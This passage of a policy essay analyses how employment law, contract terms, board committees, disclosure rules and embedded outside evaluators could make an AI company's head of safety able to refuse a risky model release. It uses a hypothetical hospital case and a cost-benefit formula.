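The head of safety can improve her position by emailing her manager to explain the danger, because she has then made a report as well as refused to sign. But in California, the company could argue that it would have dismissed her for refusing even if she had never sent the email. If refusing is not itself protected, a court might accept the refusal as a legitimate, independent reason for dismissing her. The tester is easier to defend because she only made a report.

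If a judge granted a temporary order, the tester might keep her job in California, and both employees might keep theirs in New York. Even then, the company could take away their projects or leave them out of meetings, and to challenge that they would have to prove a second act of retaliation. The head of safety in California would be unlikely to get her job back unless she could show that the launch broke a law or that the company had punished her for the email.

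Recovering unvested equity is harder than recovering salary. In 2009, the California Supreme Court held that the bank Citigroup did not owe a former employee the restricted shares he had forfeited by resigning before they vested. The tester can't simply claim her unvested shares as unpaid wages, so she would have to prove that her dismissal was unlawful and that she would otherwise have stayed until they vested.

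Suppose a safety employee lost her job with $3 million of shares left to vest at $100,000 a month. If a court reinstated her after a year, she would have missed $1.2 million of vesting. The court could include this in her compensation or restore her original schedule, but the parties might dispute the value of the shares, particularly if the price had tripled and then halved. The federal bill would double her back pay, but its text doesn't specify whether lost shares count as pay. If they did, she could receive $2.4 million for that year's shares. If they didn't, doubling a $200,000 salary would give her $400,000, and she would have to claim the shares separately.

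Even an uncertain legal claim might make someone more willing to object. In the formula for a single objection, the head of safety's expected loss from dismissal was $350,000. A 40% chance of eventually recovering everything she lost would reduce this to $210,000. With a 10% chance of harm, she would then object if preventing the harm were worth more than $5 million to her, compared with $7.8 million without the claim. This calculation leaves out the legal bills and the years of waiting, which would matter most to someone with a mortgage or an expiring visa.

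None of these laws lets either employee stop the release. If the launch broke the company's framework, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation under SB 53, which is small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. The attorney general can also ask a court for an injunction under other laws, as the state did when it sued OpenAI in November, four months after the Hugging Face breach. For an injunction to stop this release, the tester's report would have to lead to such a case and a judge would have to grant the order before Thursday.

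## What terms would make a refusal credible?

Where the law doesn't protect a refusal, the company can promise protection in the head of safety's contract and change its rules on who may release a model. Company executives, auditors and bank officers already have many such terms, but no leading AI company has publicly offered all of them to a safety officer.

### Pay that survives a dismissal

The head of safety's contract could let her shares keep vesting on the original schedule after a dismissal, unless the company proved serious misconduct to a court or an independent arbitrator. Senior executives in the United States often negotiate similar terms, which define "cause" narrowly and let some unvested shares vest if the company dismisses them without cause.

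If a company gave this protection to ten people, each with $3 million still to vest, and dismissed one every two years without proving misconduct, it would pay out an average of $1.5 million a year. OpenAI spent about that much per employee on stock-based pay in 2025.

The company might then have to pay someone who was honest but bad at the job. It could limit this cost by capping the protection at two years of vesting and offering it only to people who sign off on releases. But excluding poor performance would defeat the purpose, because an executive can describe almost any unwelcome refusal as poor judgement.

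The definition of misconduct matters just as much. A phrase like "breach of trust", which OpenAI used about the three researchers it dismissed, could cover nearly anything. The contract could instead list offences, such as selling secrets or falsifying test results, and require a written charge with evidence. Even then, an arbitrator might side with the company after a dismissal. In the formula for a single objection, the unprotected head of safety objects only if h·B, the chance of harm times the value to her of averting it, exceeds $780,000. Guaranteed vesting lowers this threshold to $180,000, but a 20% chance of losing in arbitration would raise it to $300,000.

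Guaranteed severance would cover her other losses. The company could promise a year's salary without asking her to give up her right to sue or criticise it. It could also pay her legal bills as they arrive, which Delaware law allows companies to do for directors and officers. By contrast, California's SB 53 lets an employee recover legal fees only if she wins. Several months of paid notice might also help someone on an H-1B visa, because the 60 days to find a new sponsor usually start after the last day for which the employer pays a salary.

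Severance does little by itself. If it cut her other losses from $500,000 to $200,000, h·B would still have to exceed $720,000. But if her vesting were already safe, the same severance would lower that threshold from $180,000 to $120,000. Executives may object that this makes it too easy to pick a fight, but a year's salary is modest compensation for losing a senior post in a small industry.

### Cash, bonuses and fixed terms

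Paying safety staff more cash and less equity may do little to make a refusal credible, because future salary is as easy to lose as unvested shares. Suppose the company replaced half of the head of safety's shares with cash of the same value, and no other employer would match her new salary. She would have less to lose from a fall in the share price but just as much from a dismissal. On the earlier figures, h·B would have to exceed $740,000, which is little improvement.

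An automatic plan to sell her vested shares might work better. It would turn wealth that depends on the launch into cash, and she would not have to choose a sale date that might look suspicious. A private company could buy the shares back. But she would also have less to lose if an accident lowered the share price, and people who would have joined for the shares might go elsewhere. The company could let her keep some shares that she couldn't sell for several years but wouldn't forfeit if dismissed.

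A safety employee's bonus should not depend on a launch date or on the approval of the executive who wants the launch. EU banking rules already separate the pay of control staff from the results of the units they check. But someone must still judge her work, and a bonus based on the chief executive's general impression would reward agreement with him. The simplest solution is to pay no bonus. A board committee that wanted to reward good work could score her forecasts of small, frequent events, such as whether outside testers will break a new filter within a month, but disasters are too rare for it to score her forecasts of them.

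A single fixed term would protect the officer from quiet non-renewal. The US Comptroller General, who runs Congress's audit office, serves one 15-year term and so doesn't have to worry about reappointment. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, by contrast, serve renewable one-year terms. Fifteen years would be too long in AI, but a single four-year term would cover several generations of models. If the officer's knowledge went out of date, a committee could move her to other work on full pay, provided it gave its reasons in writing. She might still try to please her next employer in her last year, which a fixed term can't prevent.

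### A board committee and a required signature

If a committee of outside directors appointed the head of safety, set her pay and had to approve her removal, the chief executive could not quickly dismiss and replace her. In the formula, halving the risk of dismissal has the same effect as doubling the chance that an objection succeeds. Either change would lower the required h·B from $780,000 to $430,000.

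The committee would need time and independent information about her work. It could also want growth as much as the executives do, as some bank boards did before the financial crisis. Legal duties can reduce this problem. OpenAI's directors must consider only its mission in safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the company's original restructuring plan, regards this duty as the most important of the 20 concessions it counts in OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general. Directors of an ordinary company have no such duty unless the company adopts one.

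A safety employee's refusal is more likely to work if a rule bars any release without her signature. The rule has to define a release broadly enough to include previews, access through a cloud partner and wider use inside the company. It works better if the company's software also blocks a release without her digital approval, since an engineer could otherwise skip the step by mistake or under orders.

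The main cost of a refusal is delay. If a launch brings in $20 million a week, a six-week refusal postpones $120 million of revenue, and a rival may take some of it permanently. The company could reduce this cost by limiting how long she can refuse alone. For example, her refusal might hold for 14 days, after which the committee would have to decide. The model would stay unreleased until it did. Two weeks would be long enough for part-time directors to hear from both her and the executives.

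### Explaining and disclosing an override

Putting the reasons for an override in writing takes very little effort. NASA's administrator gave his reasons when he overruled his head of safety in 2006, so people could later judge them. A company's lawyers might prefer a bland sentence about "all relevant considerations". The rules could prevent this by requiring the named decider to state, before the release, which of the safety head's findings he rejects, on what evidence, and what event after the launch would show that he was wrong.

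Executives would hesitate more to override a refusal if someone outside the company learned of it each time. Under US securities rules, a listed company that changes its auditor must promptly tell investors and describe certain recent disagreements, and the former auditor writes a letter saying whether the description is right. A similar rule for heads of safety would produce two signed accounts of any disputed dismissal, one from the company giving its specific reasons and one from the person dismissed.

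The largest developers already send California's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so they could send notices of overrides there too. The proposed FRONTIER Act would require larger developers to have an independent compliance audit every year and publish assessments of the catastrophic risks of internal use every quarter, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. The auditor could check the company's list of overrides against the head of safety's files.

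Immediate public disclosure would be dangerous in the hospital case, because it could alert attackers to flaws that hospitals had not yet fixed. A confidential notice within three days and a public summary after 90 days would reduce that risk. A harder problem is that executives who fear disclosure will try to avoid it, perhaps by pressing the head of safety to change "I refuse" to "I have concerns" so that there is no override to disclose. The company could keep every version of her recommendation, with the names of those who asked for changes, but it would have no record of requests made in private conversation.

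### The "Right to Warn" and published policies

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the "Right to Warn" letter. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

The letter set out four commitments for AI companies to make. A company would not forbid criticism about risks or take away vested equity because of it. It would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation. It would also let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets. It would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

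OpenAI and Anthropic have since dropped most of their non-disparagement terms and set up internal channels for reports. No leading company has publicly accepted the final commitment, understandably, because an employee would decide for herself that the other routes had failed, and she might reveal a dangerous flaw or a valuable design by mistake. The signatories partly met this objection by agreeing that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. Good channels would therefore reduce a company's risk, but it would still have to trust the judgement of a frustrated employee. The head of safety would also hardly have time to try every channel between Monday and Thursday.

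OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it did so only after press reports about its exit terms. Anthropic has since published detailed rules for reporting breaches of its scaling policy.

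A company can easily publish its whistleblowing policy, which lets job candidates compare it with other employers' policies before signing and lets a court see what the company promised. But even an excellent policy may describe a hotline that nobody trusts. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies, has therefore asked companies to publish evidence of how well their systems work as well as the rules. Useful figures would include how many reports staff made, how long investigations took and how many people complained of retaliation. These figures might identify someone in a small safety team, so an outside auditor could check them and publish only ranges.

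### Rules on talking to outsiders

Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with outside auditors, Hindustan Times reported. Good rules would list the organisations, the permitted topics and the approved messaging systems, and name someone who must answer questions about doubtful cases in writing within a day.

Anthropic's rule for METR tells staff to share information with METR's team except in listed categories, such as model architectures, so employees can assume they may discuss anything not on the list. OpenAI's arrangement with another evaluator, Apollo Research, lets the evaluators talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;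 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

If the head of safety were not on such a list, she could not ask an evaluator to check her hospital results without the company finding out first.

Detailed rules can also make dismissal easier, since an employer can find a technical breach in almost anyone's messages. The rules could include a safe harbour that lets the company correct an employee who makes an honest mistake while talking to an approved evaluator, but not dismiss her for it. The company could still dismiss someone who deliberately passed on secrets.

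### Evaluators with no shares to lose

An embedded evaluator has no equity in the company and no manager there. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared them to the inspectors regulators station in large banks. But Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement, while a bank can't remove its inspectors.

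Anthropic reserves this access for METR and places other evaluators in two lower tiers. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI's arrangements have been more restrictive. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to its pilot, which ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that both researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary.

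METR's separate inquiry into the Hugging Face breach began with only two days on site and eventually had six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, and investigator Ryan Greenblatt said the agents' analyses often lacked key details or were wrong. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the article's account of the inquiry draws on the investigators' own statements.

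Four evaluators signed agreements with OpenAI in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi welcomed the work but thought it fell well short of Altman's promise of employee-level access, partly because none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied to critics that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

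| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | No prior approval; Anthropic can remove only narrow categories, and METR can describe and dispute removals |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Two people for three weeks, with escorts | Broad summary only; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |
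| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with conversations limited mainly to approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and tests | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

The limit on Transluce would matter in the hospital case. The company is using the model only internally until Thursday, so an evaluator with the same terms could not warn the public in time. But Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and it can go directly to the committee if OpenAI's executives don't resolve a dispute over access or redactions. OpenAI's head of safety has no published right to do the same. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms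 the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

### What evaluators still depend on

METR does not accept payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. Losing a company's goodwill would not bankrupt METR, but it can't examine an unreleased model without the company's consent. An evaluator who expects to lose access may soften a finding, much as an employee may soften a memo to protect her bonus.

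Control over publication can make the problem worse. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. A few weeks earlier, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. This safeguard takes little effort and lets readers know whether the missing evidence matters.

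An evaluator's staff may also hope to work for the company they are judging, or the company may want to buy the evaluator. Zvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists cooling-off periods and conflict disclosures among its protocols.

Companies are cautious about giving evaluators access because they worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, and because every additional organisation is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their tests less rigorous and their conclusions less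 certain.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that even full access isn't enough, because "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He is probably right about a general audit. But if the company had to send the evaluators a copy of each refusal by the head of safety, they would know which documents to read first. The evaluators could not stop the hospital launch, but a second opinion from people with no shares in the company might persuade the directors, and executives would find it harder to dismiss the head of safety's concern as personal.

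### The case against a veto

If a company has to give its head of safety a veto, it may choose someone who will rarely use it. Suppose an independent expert, working as an adviser, would notice 80% of dangerous models and persuade the chief executive to stop half of those, or 40% of the total. A more compliant officer with a veto might notice only 30% and block all of those, so the company would stop fewer dangerous models than it would have without the veto.

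This objection is strong against a veto alone, but much weaker if directors also appoint the officer. If they chose the expert and gave her the veto, she could stop up to 80%. They could require experience in testing models, interview outside candidates and publish their reasons for the choice. But most directors know less about AI than the executives do, and the chief executive will probably recommend candidates. He might also discourage the best ones by giving the officer a small team.

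An officer with strong protection might also be too cautious, and some delays leave people less safe, for example if the new model would have helped hospitals find and fix their own flaws. The 14-day limit helps because it gives the committee the final decision. The officer should also have to state which test result or repair would change her mind. If she can't name one, she may be objecting to the company's whole direction, a question the directors should settle separately.

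She might also use delay as leverage. A head of safety who has asked for more computing power all year could hint that she will sign sooner if she gets it. The request may be reasonable, because testers who lack resources can't judge a model properly, but budgets shouldn't be decided by a veto over one product. The rules could limit her grounds for refusal to the risks of that release, and she could take her budget request directly to the committee.

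Requiring the safety officer's signature can also blur responsibility. Engineers may take less care if they expect her to catch their mistakes, and after an accident the chief executive can say that the safety officer approved the launch. Having the chief executive sign too would make this harder. The safety officer would certify what her team tested and found, and the chief executive would certify that he had read her report and accepted the remaining risk. US law already requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports personally. As with those reports, signing can become routine, so the certificate should name the risks.

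### Terms for a hypothetical head of safety

The terms below would fit on about a page. They use the letters from the formula, where s is the chance that her objection succeeds, h is the chance of harm, d is the chance of dismissal, U is her unvested equity, J is her other losses from dismissal, and E is her vested equity.

| Clause | Effect in the formula | How a determined chief executive could get round it |
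|---|---|---|
| A committee of outside directors appoints her for a single four-year term and sets her pay. Only the committee can remove her or close her team. | Lowers d | Recommend only compliant candidates, or persuade the directors that she is difficult |
| If the company dismisses her, her shares vest on schedule for two more years unless it proves a listed offence. | Lowers the expected loss of U | Search her messages for a listed offence, or make new grants small |
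| She receives a year's salary and her legal costs as they arise, with no promise of silence. | Lowers J | Offer her a much larger sum to leave quietly |
| She has a fixed salary and no launch bonus, and an automatic plan sells her vested shares. | Lowers E | Hint at a bigger job after the launch |
| No model goes to outside users or into wider internal use without her signature. | Raises s | Call the launch a "test", or divide it into steps too small to count |
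| She receives the final model and all test results ten working days before a decision. Further training restarts the period. | Makes her estimate of h more accurate | Send her thousands of pages and too few staff to read them |
| She must give reasons for a refusal and say what would change her mind. It holds for 14 days, and then until the committee decides. | Raises s, and discourages refusals when h is very low | Brief the directors before she can, or claim an emergency |
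| Directors who override her sign written reasons. A regulator receives them within three days, and the public gets a summary after 90. | Raises s | Press her to soften her report so that there is nothing to override |
| She may discuss any safety finding with the committee, regulators and named evaluators without permission. The company may not dismiss her for an honest mistake in doing so. | Raises s and lowers d | End the evaluators' access, or keep sensitive findings from her |

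Suppose these terms halved her risk of dismissal to 5% and raised her chance of success from 50% to 80%. If her $3 million of unvested equity vested at $100,000 a month, a two-year cap would cover $2.4 million of it. Allowing for a possible finding of misconduct, assume she would expect to lose $1 million. Suppose also that severance cut her other losses to $200,000 and that she had already sold half her vested shares. She would then object if h·B were more than about $115,000, compared with $780,000 without the terms. If averting the harm were worth $10 million to her, she would object to a release with only a 1.2% chance of causing it, so the committee needs to have the final decision.

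Suppose the chief executive fills the committee with allies but leaves her contract unchanged. If her risk of dismissal rose to 20% and her chance of success fell to 30%, h·B would have to exceed $840,000. That is more than if she had no special terms, even though she would still have her severance and most of her shares. To prevent this, the company would have to put the choice of directors beyond his control, for example by giving it to a body like Anthropic's trust.
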